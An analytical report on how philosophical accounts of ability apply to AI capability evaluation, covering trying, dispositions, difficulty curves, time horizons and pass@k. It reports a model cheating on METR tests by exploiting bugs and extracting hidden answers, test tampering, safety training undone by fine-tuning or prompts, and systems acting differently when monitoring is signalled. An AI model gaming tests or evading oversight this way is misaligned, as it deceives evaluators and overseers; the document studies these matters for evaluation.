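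Kittle puts the same point as a dilemma. In the accounts he criticises, trying to do something is acting, under a description that leaves open whether the action succeeds. Asking whether Larry can try is therefore already asking what Larry can do. If the condition about available actions describes the ability to try incorrectly, the counterexamples return. If it describes this ability correctly, it is already an account of ability, and the conditional adds nothing. Mandelkern and colleagues say they want to elucidate "can", not define it in terms of something simpler, but Kittle thinks the dilemma applies anyway.

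Kearl and Wallace infer that future attempts to reduce ability to conditionals will probably fail because past attempts have failed. They object to using conditionals to explain what agency is, but allow that an account of what "can" means may take the ability to try as given. An evaluator could usually take it as given too, since testing a model's arithmetic doesn't require a theory of agency. But this assumption leaves a serious gap when a model never attempts a task, which can happen because developers train models to refuse certain tasks.

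Another difficulty is that many things with abilities don't try to do anything, such as an elevator that can carry 3,000 pounds. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that somebody else does the trying. An operator could load the elevator and press "up", and if he tried to, the elevator would carry the load. Kittle objects that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction even if nobody could do anything to bring this about.

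Applied to AI, the elevator proposal would make "this model can write malware" true if ordinary users who tried to get malware from it would succeed. That is useful to know, but the proposal conflates what a model can do with what people can do with it. Harding and Sharadin keep the two apart by looking for something in the model's own behaviour that can stand in for trying.

### The definition for models

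Harding and Sharadin start from the orthodox analysis, on which a model can do X if some set of background conditions makes it reliably do X, and they add an if-clause. On their definition, a model can do X just in case there is a set of background conditions under which this conditional holds reliably from one query to the next:

- if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at doing X,
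- then the output succeeds at X.

They call the if-clause "trying" for convenience, and their account doesn't depend on whether it describes real trying. An output can be directed at X and still fail, just as someone can add two numbers and get the wrong total.

Requiring the conditional to hold across queries helps with a problem that Schwarz's *An argument against conditional accounts of ability* raises for simpler versions. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, water is rising, and you can block only one shaft. The miners are in shaft A, but you don't know this. If you tried to save them, you would block A, merely because you like the letter. Bob is in the same position but prefers the letter B, so he would block B. The simpler account implies that you can save the miners and Bob can't, even though you differ only in which letter you prefer.

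Two models may differ in the same way on a multiple-choice question that neither understands, if one tends to pick the first option and the other the second. The model whose tendency happens to match the correct answer would count as having the ability. Over many questions with the options shuffled, both models score at chance and the apparent difference disappears. The shuffling is necessary because a test whose correct answers were mostly listed first would favor the first model. Schwarz suspects that his objection also affects accounts that require a high rate of success across possible situations.

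A reader of Schwarz's post offered a case in which the conditional account seems right. Two people enter a maze with a time limit. Each has a rule of thumb that works in many mazes, but only one of the rules works in this one. It seems natural to say that one person can solve the maze and the other can't, and Schwarz shares this intuition. One explanation he considers is that a person's rule of thumb is less random than a choice between two letters, so we tend to hold it fixed when we ask what the person can do.

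### Adding 23 and 34

Evaluators can use this definition only if they can tell what the model was trying to do when it produced an output. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test based on the idea that a good explanation also predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. If a model answered "57" because it was adding 23 and 34, its answer should change if the numbers change and stay the same if only the wording changes. This gives the test two conditions, which we can call sensitivity and stability.

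- Sensitivity: the output changes when the evaluator makes a change to the input that is relevant to the task.
- Stability: the output stays the same when the evaluator makes a change that is irrelevant to the task.

A relevant change alters the query, which here is the pair of numbers. An irrelevant change alters the input but not the query. The table shows one change of each kind applied to three prompts, and what to expect from a model that adds when asked to and otherwise follows instructions.

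| Prompt | Original output | With 24 in place of 23 | With "plus" in place of "+" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | another random number | another random number |

All three original outputs are correct, but only the plain question's output passes both conditions. If the prompt tells the model to output 57, the answer stays the same when the numbers change, so it fails on sensitivity. If the prompt tells the model to output a random number, the answer usually changes when "+" becomes "plus", so it fails on stability.

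The evaluator can also test the rival explanation that the model is repeating a number from its instructions. If it is, changing "output 57" to "output 61" should change the answer to 61, while changing "output" to "say" should make no difference.

One change of each kind isn't always enough. There are 11 whole numbers from 50 to 60, so a random answer has a 1 in 11 chance of staying the same when the evaluator rewords the question. With three rewordings, the chance that it stays the same every time falls to 1 in 1,331.

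The sensitivity condition makes sense only for changes that should alter the answer. If the question changes from 23 + 34 to 22 + 35, the right answer is still 57, so a model that adds correctly would give the same output and appear to fail. But this change can still help show whether a model is adding. A model that multiplies when asked to add would answer 782 to the original question, 782 to a reworded version, and 816 when 24 replaces 23, so it would pass both conditions. With 22 + 35 it would answer 770, and since the sum hasn't changed, this shows that it isn't adding. Harding and Sharadin make the general point that, to rule out a rival explanation, evaluators have to find changes for which the two explanations predict different outputs.

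A model that writes a program at temperature 1 will produce different text on almost every attempt, even with the same prompt. To judge whether longer outputs like these are the same, the evaluator has to compare what the programs do rather than their wording, and also measure how much their behavior varies between attempts with the same prompt.

### The evaluation protocol

Harding and Sharadin build the test into a procedure for deciding whether a model can do X.

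1. Choose an operationalisation construct for X and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and run the model on every query under each of them.
3. Apply a test of trying, fixed in advance, to every output, and discard the outputs that fail it.
4. Conclude that the model can do X if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries that remain. Otherwise conclude that it can't.

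Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 different programming specifications. The model declines 60 of them and writes programs for the other 40, of which 36 work. Its overall success rate is 36%. If the protocol counts all 40 programs as tries and none of the 60 refusals, it gives a rate of 36 out of 40, or 90%. A buyer who needs all 100 programs should care about the 36%, while someone who wants to know how good the model is at programming learns more from the 90%.

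The evaluator has to decide in advance what counts as a real attempt. Otherwise, anyone who wanted a high score could look at the failures and then say the model hadn't really tried.

### Memorised answers and shortcuts

The same test can exclude successes that have little to do with the ability in question. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Kıcıman and colleagues, who studied whether language models can reason about causes. They used the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a published dataset, among other material, and showed that GPT-4 had largely memorised it. A right answer on this dataset could therefore come from recall. The remedy is to use new examples that the model can't have seen in training, since it can't recall answers to those.

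Evaluators often can't check whether an example is new, because companies keep their training data private. They can instead give the model part of a test item and see whether it supplies the rest from memory. Harding and Sharadin concede that such tests can be wrong and see this as a reason for developers to be more open about their data. There is also no agreement on how much an evaluator must reword a question before it counts as different from the one the model memorised.

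Unlike memorisation, a shortcut can work on new examples, as long as they resemble the old ones. For example, BERT tends to accept any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises, which is one of three rules that McCoy and colleagues identified in 2019.

If the premise and the conclusion are both "The nurse thanked the driver", the conclusion follows and the word-overlap rule gives the right answer. If we change the conclusion to "The driver thanked the nurse", it no longer follows, but all the words still match, so the rule gives the same answer and fails on sensitivity. If we change the conclusion to "The nurse expressed her gratitude to the driver", it still follows, but fewer words match, so the rule may give a different answer and fail on stability. BERT is now mostly of historical interest, but evaluators can use changes like these to test any model.

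Harding and Sharadin accept some successes that depend on shortcuts. If a rule of thumb gave the right answer for every possible vase, they would accept that Kevin can detect forgeries by using it. They count a success as coincidental only if the shortcut would give the wrong answer in some possible case. They also limit the evaluator to changing the question in ways the model could encounter in use. If all its users will write in English, the evaluator shouldn't translate the question into Finnish and count a changed answer against the model.

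Because of this limit, some claims about ability are relative to a setting, as when the auctioneer handles only the vases that Kevin has memorised.

Requiring that the model try would also exclude a program that passes its test suite by tampering with the tests, because tampering explains that success better than programming does.

### What safety training changes

Developers often train a language model further on people's judgments of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This leads the model to refuse many harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that the training changes how often the model tries a task, but usually not whether it would succeed if it tried.

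Imagine that before this training a model attempts a harmful task in 900 of 1,000 runs and succeeds in 810. After the training, it attempts the task in 10 of 1,000 runs and succeeds in 9. Its success rate across all runs falls from 81% to 0.9%, but it still succeeds in 90% of its attempts, so on the conditional account its ability is as strong as before.

They offer several pieces of evidence that real training works in this way. It changes the parameters much less than the earlier training did, and the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's behaviour. Qi and colleagues found that a little further training undoes it, even when the trainers have no harmful purpose. Suitable prompts can also get around it. If the training had destroyed the underlying skill, the skill would probably be harder to recover. The argument applies to the methods in use around 2023, and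 it doesn't show that heavier training would also leave skills intact.

Researchers who study ways around safety training already rely on an informal notion of trying. Zou and colleagues counted an attack on a model as successful if the model made "a reasonable attempt" at the harmful task, even if its instructions would not have worked. Harding and Sharadin think their test could make such judgments less dependent on the person who reads the output. They also distinguish trying from succeeding with ordinary prompts. Putting worked examples in a prompt can help a model recognise which task it should attempt, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it tries.

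### A model that never tries

In theory, safety training could work so well that no prompt would get the model to attempt a certain kind of output, such as hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think we would then want to say that the training had removed the ability. But, as with Larry and the candy, it may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, in which case their definition implies that it still has the ability.

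They reply first that the conditional may be neither true nor false here, because their notion of trying is so thin. They also borrow the repair by Mandelkern and colleagues and require an action that is practically available to the model. They treat an action as available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce a text that would count as performing it. If perfect training reduces this probability to almost zero under every prompt, the action is no longer available and the model has lost the ability, but the ability remains if some prompt still makes an attempt likely.

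This gives sensible results, but it supports Kittle's suspicion that the added condition is mainly responsible for them. It also brings back the question of where to set a probability floor, which the conditional was supposed to make less important, and it weakens the distinction between ability and propensity, since a model that becomes less likely to try under any prompt gradually loses the ability too.

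A related gap in the protocol is that if a model never tries, the evaluator discards every output and has none left to assess. This happens with UNIFORM, the random-token model, because its outputs aren't directed at anything. Someone could argue that UNIFORM has never failed when it tried. To give sensible verdicts, the protocol needs a minimum number of genuine attempts. If the model makes fewer, the evaluator reports that the test was inconclusive.

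### Few attempts, and guesses that disappear

Even when a model tries some of the queries, it may try too few for evaluators to judge its reliability. If it tries 4 of 100 queries and succeeds on all 4, its success rate is 100%, but a model that succeeds in only 47% of its attempts would also get four out of four about one time in 20. A model that succeeds in 94% of its attempts would get 50 out of 50 also about one time in 20. Harding and Sharadin recognise this problem and say the evidence is stronger the more queries the model tries. They advise caution when it tries only a narrow range of queries, and suggest that evaluators might then examine its internal states as well as its outputs.

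The range of problems a model solves matters as much as the number. If a model attempts only sums that need no carrying and gets all fifty right, that is good evidence that it can do easy sums, but it doesn't show that the model can add in general.

The stability condition can also remove failures that ought to count. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 multiple-choice questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest. It would get about 62 right. If the evaluator then asks each question in three more wordings and discards those whose answers change, all 50 questions the model knows remain. A random guess stays the same through three rewordings only 1 time in 64, so on average fewer than one of the 50 guessed questions remains. The model then scores about 99% on the questions that are left.

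The behavioural test counts a student who guesses because she doesn't know the answer as not trying, even though we would ordinarily say she is, because guessing explains her answer better than knowledge of the subject does. So the test may mistake a lack of ability for a lack of effort, most likely when a model is weak at the task. Reporting the share of queries that pass the test would reveal the problem, since 99% of 51 questions is plainly different from 99% of 100. Evaluators could also distinguish unstable answers from refusals, and count an unstable answer as a failure if the model was evidently answering the question.

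### Tasks and explanations that the test cannot separate

For some tasks it is hard to find an irrelevant change. Harding and Sharadin give translation as an example, because almost any change to a sentence should change its translation. Very specific abilities raise the same problem. They reply that the behavioural test is only one way to apply the definition, and that evaluators may need to look inside the model when the test doesn't fit.

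They may concede too much about translation. They define an irrelevant change as one that alters the input but not the query, and an evaluator can make such a change by rewording the request while keeping the sentence to be translated the same. If the model is translating, "put this into French" should produce much the same result as "translate this into French". The model might still have memorised the translation, but testing it on new sentences would help rule that out.

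Behavioural tests have a deeper limit because several explanations can fit the same behaviour. If two abilities would produce identical outputs under all background conditions, no such test can tell them apart. Harding and Sharadin mention the dispute over whether language models understand words or are only sensitive to which words tend to occur together. They add that evaluators can't make the same assumptions about a model that psychologists make about people, even if the experiments look alike.

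They recommend humility about such cases and further research on what happens inside models. Researchers could find the internal state that appears to represent the number 23, change it to represent 24, and see whether the answer rises from 57 to 58. If it does, that is evidence that the model uses its representation of the number to work out the sum, which the output alone can't show. The experiment depends on identifying the right internal state, so it replaces some uncertainty about behaviour with uncertainty about how to interpret the model's calculations.

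## Ability as a disposition that comes in degrees

We can find out how fragile a type of glass is without studying its molecules, by striking samples harder and harder until they break. Fragility is a disposition, a property that shows in what a thing would do under certain conditions, and a glass has it even if nobody ever strikes it. Dispositional accounts treat ability similarly. An evaluator who accepts one would study a model's arithmetic by making the sums harder and recording how the success rate changes, and she wouldn't need to know anything about the model's internal states.

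A simple conditional doesn't define a disposition any better than it defines an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam, which is still fragile but wouldn't break if struck, because the packing masks the disposition. In 2008 the philosopher Michael Fara proposed defining ability directly as a disposition. On his account, a person is able to do A in certain circumstances if she is disposed to do A when she tries to in those circumstances. Randolph Clarke replied that if something would stop a person from doing A, and she has no say over whether it is there, then in one ordinary sense she isn't able to do A, whatever her dispositions are.

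Voudouris and colleagues compare a content filter around a language model to a protective box around a glass. They advise evaluators to say whether they are measuring the model alone or the model with its filter.

In *Are Abilities Dispositions?* (2019), the philosopher Barbara Vetter observes that abilities tend to be stable, robust features that we can rely on in many situations. One success can't show that a model has such a feature, so a dispositional account needs a standard for how much success is enough, and in which situations.

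### Enough successes in the relevant situations

The philosopher Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, puts both questions into the definition. On the simplest form of her success view, S has the ability to do X if and only if S does X in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to do X. She calls this proportion the modal success rate:

modal success rate = (relevant situations in which S intends to do X and does it) / (relevant situations in which S intends to do X)

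S's track record covers only the attempts S actually made, while the modal success rate also covers attempts that nobody made, with other random draws and perhaps other prompts. In the programming example, the track record is 2 successes in 100 attempts, which is evidence about the modal success rate.

The success view takes the idea of possible situations from the possible-outcome account and the link between trying and succeeding from the conditional account. It gives better results than either account in several cases. A good golfer who misses an easy putt would sink it in most relevant situations, so he is able to make it. A hopeless darts player would hit the bullseye in very few, so he isn't able to hit it, even when he happens to do so.

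Jaster also accounts for people who can't try. If we hold fixed that Len is in a coma, there are no relevant situations in which he intends to take a walk. His modal success rate is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so it isn't sufficiently high and he lacks the ability. Similarly, a model that safety training has stopped from ever attempting a task lacks the ability if we hold the training fixed, but may have it if we include situations in which someone has undone the training.

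Jaster uses "intends" rather than "tries" because many philosophers regard trying as an action. If she used "tries", she could be asked to explain the ability to try, and then the ability to try to try. It is unclear whether language models intend anything. But Jaster extends her view to abilities that people exercise without intending to, such as digesting food, and an evaluator could also replace intention with Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test. The result would be close to Harding and Sharadin's own definition, with a proportion in place of "reliably".

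According to Jaster, what counts as "sufficient" and "relevant" depends on the context of the person who ascribes the ability. A buyer might consider only the prompts that her own staff will write, and require success in 99% of cases. A safety team might include every prompt that an attacker could write, and treat 1% as enough. Both could then be right even if they disagree about whether the same model "can" write malware.

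This is a reasonable description of how people talk, but it means that an ability claim is incomplete until the speaker states both the threshold and the situations it covers. Reporting the success rate instead of a yes or no removes the need for a threshold, but the evaluator still has to choose the situations. Because there are infinitely many possible situations, she also has to decide how much weight each kind gets, which in practice she does when she chooses the test questions.

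Jaster distinguishes two ways in which one ability can be greater than another. Reliability (R) is the proportion of relevant situations in which the agent succeeds at all, and achievement (A) measures how well the agent performs. In a toy model she combines them as mR + nA, where the weights m and n again depend on the context. Suppose one model writes a working program in 90 of 100 attempts, and each program scores 0.5 for quality. Another succeeds in 60 attempts, and each program scores 0.9. If failures score 0, average achievement is 0.45 for the first model and 0.54 for the second. The first model is better if only reliability matters (0.90 against 0.60) or if both weights are one half (0.675 against 0.57), while the second is better if only achievement matters.

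### Success as a function of difficulty

Jaster's proportion is a single number, and it doesn't show which situations cause the failures. Voudouris and colleagues want evaluators to measure how the chance of success changes from one kind of situation to another. They require a disposition to have a causal basis, which means that properties of the system and properties of its context jointly produce the behaviour. It must also come in degrees and allow comparisons between systems, even systems that have never faced the same test. What an evaluator should estimate, in their notation, is

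p(v | π, θ)

- v is the behaviour of interest, such as giving the correct answer to a sum.
- π (pi) stands for the properties of the context that the evaluator thinks affect the behaviour, such as the number of digits. It has nothing to do with 3.14.
- θ (theta) stands for the system's own hidden properties, which combine with the context to produce the outcome.
- p is the probability of v, given π and θ.

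To measure a disposition, the evaluator keeps the system the same, varies π and records how p changes. Voudouris and colleagues use arithmetic as an illustration but give no figures, so the following numbers are invented. Let π be n, the number of digits in each of the two numbers to be added, and let θ be the number of digits at which the model is right half the time. One simple curve is

p(v | n, θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(n − θ))

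Model A follows this curve with θ = 7. Model B adds perfectly but garbles the format of 40% of its answers, whatever their length, and the scoring software marks those wrong.

| Digits in each number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 60% |
| 4 | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | 73% | 60% |
| 8 | 27% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |

A test with equal numbers of sums of each length gives both models 60%, but the curves are much more informative. Model A is right at least 80% of the time on sums of up to five digits and is close to useless at ten. Model B's success doesn't depend on length, so its failures must have some other cause, and an evaluator who looks for it will probably find the formatting fault.

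The choice of π is a hypothesis that may be wrong. Longer sums usually involve more carrying, so Model A's trouble might come from the carries rather than the length. The evaluator could check by including sums such as 44,444,444 + 33,333,333, which are long but need no carrying. If Model A gets these right, π should include the number of carries. Voudouris and colleagues insist that evaluators define such properties before the test and independently of the results. Otherwise "difficult" would only mean "the model fails at it", so difficulty couldn't explain the failures.

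The same formula covers propensities, except that π then describes incentives. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of a system under pressure to offer advice it is not supposed to give. The evaluator could vary how well the user justifies the request, how urgent it seems, and whether anything suggests monitoring. Suppose the system gives the advice in 2% of conversations that mention monitoring and in 30% of those that don't. The advice is equally hard to write in both cases, so the difference reflects a propensity.

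Some changes affect both demands and incentives, however. A longer task is harder, but it may also give a model more reason to take a shortcut. Voudouris and colleagues accept that other categories may be useful too, and mention the time available, the tools and the clarity of the prompt as possible dimensions.

### The dispute over averages and provocations

Evaluators rarely produce such curves. For capabilities they usually report an average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. For propensities they often write prompts intended to provoke bad behaviour. Voudouris and colleagues call this elicitation, though elsewhere the word usually means finding the conditions in which a model performs best. They argue that neither practice measures a disposition.

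Their objection to averages rests on a comparison with temperature. Suppose people with no theory of heat want to know how hot a cup of tea is. They dip in several tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and their own hands, and note whether each liquid passes a mark, whether the chocolate melts and who flinches. Five of the eight indicators respond, so the people report the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would give a higher figure, but the figure depends on which indicators they happened to collect, and it gives no information about temperatures outside the range they tried. A score of 62.5% on a set of mathematics problems has the same weakness. In the addition example, changing the mix of sums so that 60% had two digits, 20% had four, 10% had six, and 5% each had eight and ten would raise Model A's score from 60% to 88% without any change in the model.

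Voudouris and colleagues add that in studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, the result can depend more on the people than on the model. They also cite a review of 445 benchmarks. Nearly half of these concerned phenomena with contested or missing definitions, and fewer than one in six used statistical tests to support comparisons. Benchmarks also need questions that people can answer and can safely ask, so they can't cover superhuman performance or the most dangerous tasks.

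Defenders of benchmarks can reply that many users only need a prediction. If a company's sums will have the same mix of lengths as the test, it should expect a 60% success rate and doesn't need to know the cause. Voudouris and colleagues accept that an average over a representative sample approaches the expected share of correct answers. Their objection applies when someone treats the average as a general ability, or when the mix of tasks changes, as it often does.

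Evaluators may also be able to improve existing benchmarks without replacing them. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* rates each test question from 0 to 5 for how much it demands of a given capability. Evaluators can then look for the level of demand at which a system starts to fail, much like the largest maze in Burden's example. A language model does the rating, which might seem circular because the questions are for testing language models. The paper answers that the rating model only applies written criteria that contain human experts' judgments. That reduces the problem, but people and models may still find different things difficult.

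Provocation covers a small set of contexts that someone chose because they seemed likely to cause trouble, so a shocking output doesn't show how close the model is to similar behaviour in ordinary use. But attackers also choose their prompts, so these contexts are the relevant ones for a developer who worries about attackers. One harmful output is also enough to show that a safeguard has failed, and the developer can repair it before anyone has worked out the full curve.

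Curves can mislead when evaluators extend them beyond the data. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing harmless tasks that share a structure with dangerous ones, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without destroying it. Suppose we could test Model A only on sums with two and four digits, where it scores 99% and 95%. A rival theory, on which each digit has a 1.2% chance of going wrong, predicts 98% and 95%. A test of ordinary size could hardly distinguish this theory from the curve, but at ten digits the curve predicts 5% and the rival theory predicts 89%. Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes tasks difficult for AI systems. Until someone does, extrapolating to dangerous tasks will often be less trustworthy than testing them directly, where that is possible.

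### Scores under four theories of capability

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that even a plain average depends on a theory, because a score is evidence of capability only if we assume something about what capability is and how it produces answers. Evaluators who report averages usually leave this assumption unstated. Jo and Wilson borrow several theories from the testing of people and apply four of them to AI.

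Under classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus random error, so capability is the average score the model would get over many tests. Item response theory accounts for each question's difficulty. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ)), where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model that gets 70% on questions of difficulty 0 has an ability of about 0.85, while one that gets 70% on questions of difficulty 1 has an ability of about 1.85.

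Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills. To answer 3 + 4 − 1, for example, a model needs both addition and subtraction. The theory allows for slips, when a model has the skills but answers wrongly, and for lucky guesses. If the chance of a slip is 10% and that of a lucky guess is 20%, a model with both skills is right 90% of the time and a model that lacks either is right 20% of the time. The fourth theory, a Bayesian network of skills, also lets some skills depend on others.

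Jo and Wilson tested seven small, openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks, such as choosing a rhyming word or spotting the sarcastic sentence. They asked each question in about 20 versions, varying the wording or format, and estimated capability under all four theories. The first two ranked the models in much the same order, but item response theory separated the models more clearly and needed fewer questions. One Qwen model was equally accurate on sarcasm and another task, but its ability score was lower on sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier.

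The two skill-based theories produced different scores for social reasoning from the same answers. Several AI models did badly at recommending films, which the cognitive diagnostic model could explain only by low social reasoning scores. The network also included world knowledge as a skill, so it attributed part of the failure to a lack of knowledge about films and produced much higher scores for social reasoning.

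Rewording the questions also changed the scores. A model's score on a benchmark's original wording was up to 15 percentage points above or below its average over the rewordings. On questions about causation, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one with the original wording but lost to it after averaging. These models are weak by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger ones. A smaller check on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini found differences of up to about 8 points on the film task, and somewhat larger ones on graduate-level science questions.

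Jo and Wilson don't think any of the theories is simply the best, and ask evaluators to state which one they use and why. Voudouris and colleagues, however, object to item response theory when evaluators estimate the difficulty of questions from the same results they use to estimate ability, as most do in AI. A question then counts as difficult if many systems failed it, whatever the reason, and a model's ability score can change when evaluators add other models to the comparison.

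Test designers can stop the shift by fixing the difficulties in advance, but that doesn't explain why a question is difficult. The explanation may not matter for ranking models on similar questions. Predicting success on a new kind of question does require it, and the stricter view seems right for that purpose.

### The time horizon

The nonprofit research group METR (2026) uses a measure close to the curve that Voudouris and colleagues recommend. This measure, a model's time horizon, is the length of task at which the model's success rate falls to 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. A horizon of five hours refers to tasks that take a person five hours, and eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s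 Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading the horizon as how long the model works.

In the notation above, v is completing the task, π is the time it takes a person, and θ is the model's properties. Human times don't depend on which tasks the model fails, so this scale avoids the circularity of estimating difficulty from failures. But a task's length is probably not what makes a model fail it. One four-hour task may have many steps, while another may require a single obscure fact. A time horizon can therefore summarise performance on METR's mix of tasks without predicting performance on a different mix.

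The 50% threshold is also a choice, and it greatly affects the measured time horizon. On METR's original suite of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Whether the model "can do" one-hour tasks depends on which threshold we use.

We can draw a rough curve through the two points if we assume that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles. The odds are 4 to 1 at 27 minutes and even at 289 minutes, about 3.4 doublings later, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about two-thirds. The success rate on a one-hour task is then about 71%, and the 90% horizon is about 7 minutes. The 99% horizon would be about 7 seconds, but that is so far from the two measured points that it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. A buyer who needs several attempts in a row to succeed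 would have to measure that directly, with a statistic such as pass^k.

The estimates are also uncertain. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a 50% horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even with the threshold fixed at 50%, the top of the range is nearly five times the bottom.

### One set of runs, three answers

In June 2026 METR published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

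METR had to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model makes ten runs on long tasks, passes six by cheating, and passes two of the other four without cheating. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we discard the cheating runs, and 80% if they count as successes. The same decision changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon by a factor of more than 20. METR doesn't connect its figures with philosophical accounts of ability. The last column of the table is this report's interpretation, and the match is loose.

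| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Nearest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | dispositional |
| Runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | conditional |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given | possible-outcome |

The highest figure counts every pass as something the model can bring about, by whatever means, so it resembles the possible-outcome account. But that account requires only one success, while the time horizon still requires success half the time. A supporter of that account could also say that cheating does not count as solving the task, in which case the cheating runs would show only that the model can get a pass.

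Discarding the cheating runs resembles Harding and Sharadin's protocol, which sets aside outputs that were not attempts at the task. It has the same weakness that their protocol has with guesses. If the model cheats mostly when it can't find an honest solution, the remaining runs are the ones it was likely to pass, and the estimate of 71 hours is too high. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper limit of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

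The 11.3-hour figure comes closest to measuring a stable rate of success at the task as METR set it, under the conditions of the test. By this measure the model is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer notes. But on Jaster's view, the calculation leaves out any run in which the model never intended to solve the task honestly, which leads back to 71 hours. Voudouris and colleagues would probably object that 11.3 hours mixes a capability with a propensity. METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. To separate capability from propensity, an evaluator could fix the bugs, vary the instructions about cheating, and see how the task-length curve changes.

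METR says that none of the three numbers robustly measures what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. It concluded from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. The cheating runs are also evidence that the model can find and exploit flaws in a computer system, an ability the time horizon was not designed to measure.

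## What repeated sampling measures

A time horizon describes how likely a single attempt is to succeed. Some users can try many times and keep the attempt that works, while others need every attempt to work. Evaluators therefore often run each task repeatedly and report one of two statistics. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k is the natural measure on the possible-outcome account, since one success is enough. Pass^k suits someone who sees ability as a stable disposition with a high threshold.

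### One task, many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives the earlier formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. By the same reasoning, the chance that all k succeed is

pass^k = pᵏ

In the programming example, where 100 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one working program, ten attempts give an 18% chance. The chance that two attempts in a row both work is 0.04%.

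Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. This holds when the evaluator starts each attempt from scratch with new random draws. Attempts are not independent if the model's context includes its earlier errors. Under greedy decoding, every attempt is the same apart from numerical noise, so pass@k and pass^k are both 0 or both 1 on each task.

In practice nobody knows p. The evaluator has n recorded attempts, of which c succeeded, and the obvious method is to use c/n in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased estimate of pass@k. Their paper introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, and it used a different formula:

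pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. With 10 attempts, 3 successes and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. The obvious method gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832.

A smaller case shows why the second figure tends to be too low. If p is 0.5, the true value of pass@2 is 0.75. An evaluator who estimates it from two attempts sees no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. For these results, the obvious method gives estimates of 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625. The formula from Chen and colleagues gives 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. The obvious method in effect puts each recorded attempt back before drawing the next, so it can count the same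 failure twice.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) later proposed pass^k for agents, meaning models that act through tools, in work such as customer service. It associates pass@k with discovering solutions in fields like programming, where tests can verify the result, and pass^k with reliability. Its estimator for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of successes in n attempts. With 8 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, this gives 56/252, or 0.222. Raising the observed success rate to the power k instead gives 0.8⁵, or 0.328, and this method overestimates pass^k on average.

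The best temperature for running a model can also depend on k. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best at pass@1 with a temperature of 0.2 and at pass@100 with 0.8. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to succeed. A published pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore describe the same model at different temperatures, and a user might not get both results with a single setting.

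### What an average hides

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of its tasks' pass@k values. Two models with the same average success rate per attempt can have very different pass@k and pass^k, as in these two invented cases.

| Success rates of the tasks | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Half the tasks have p = 1, half have p = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

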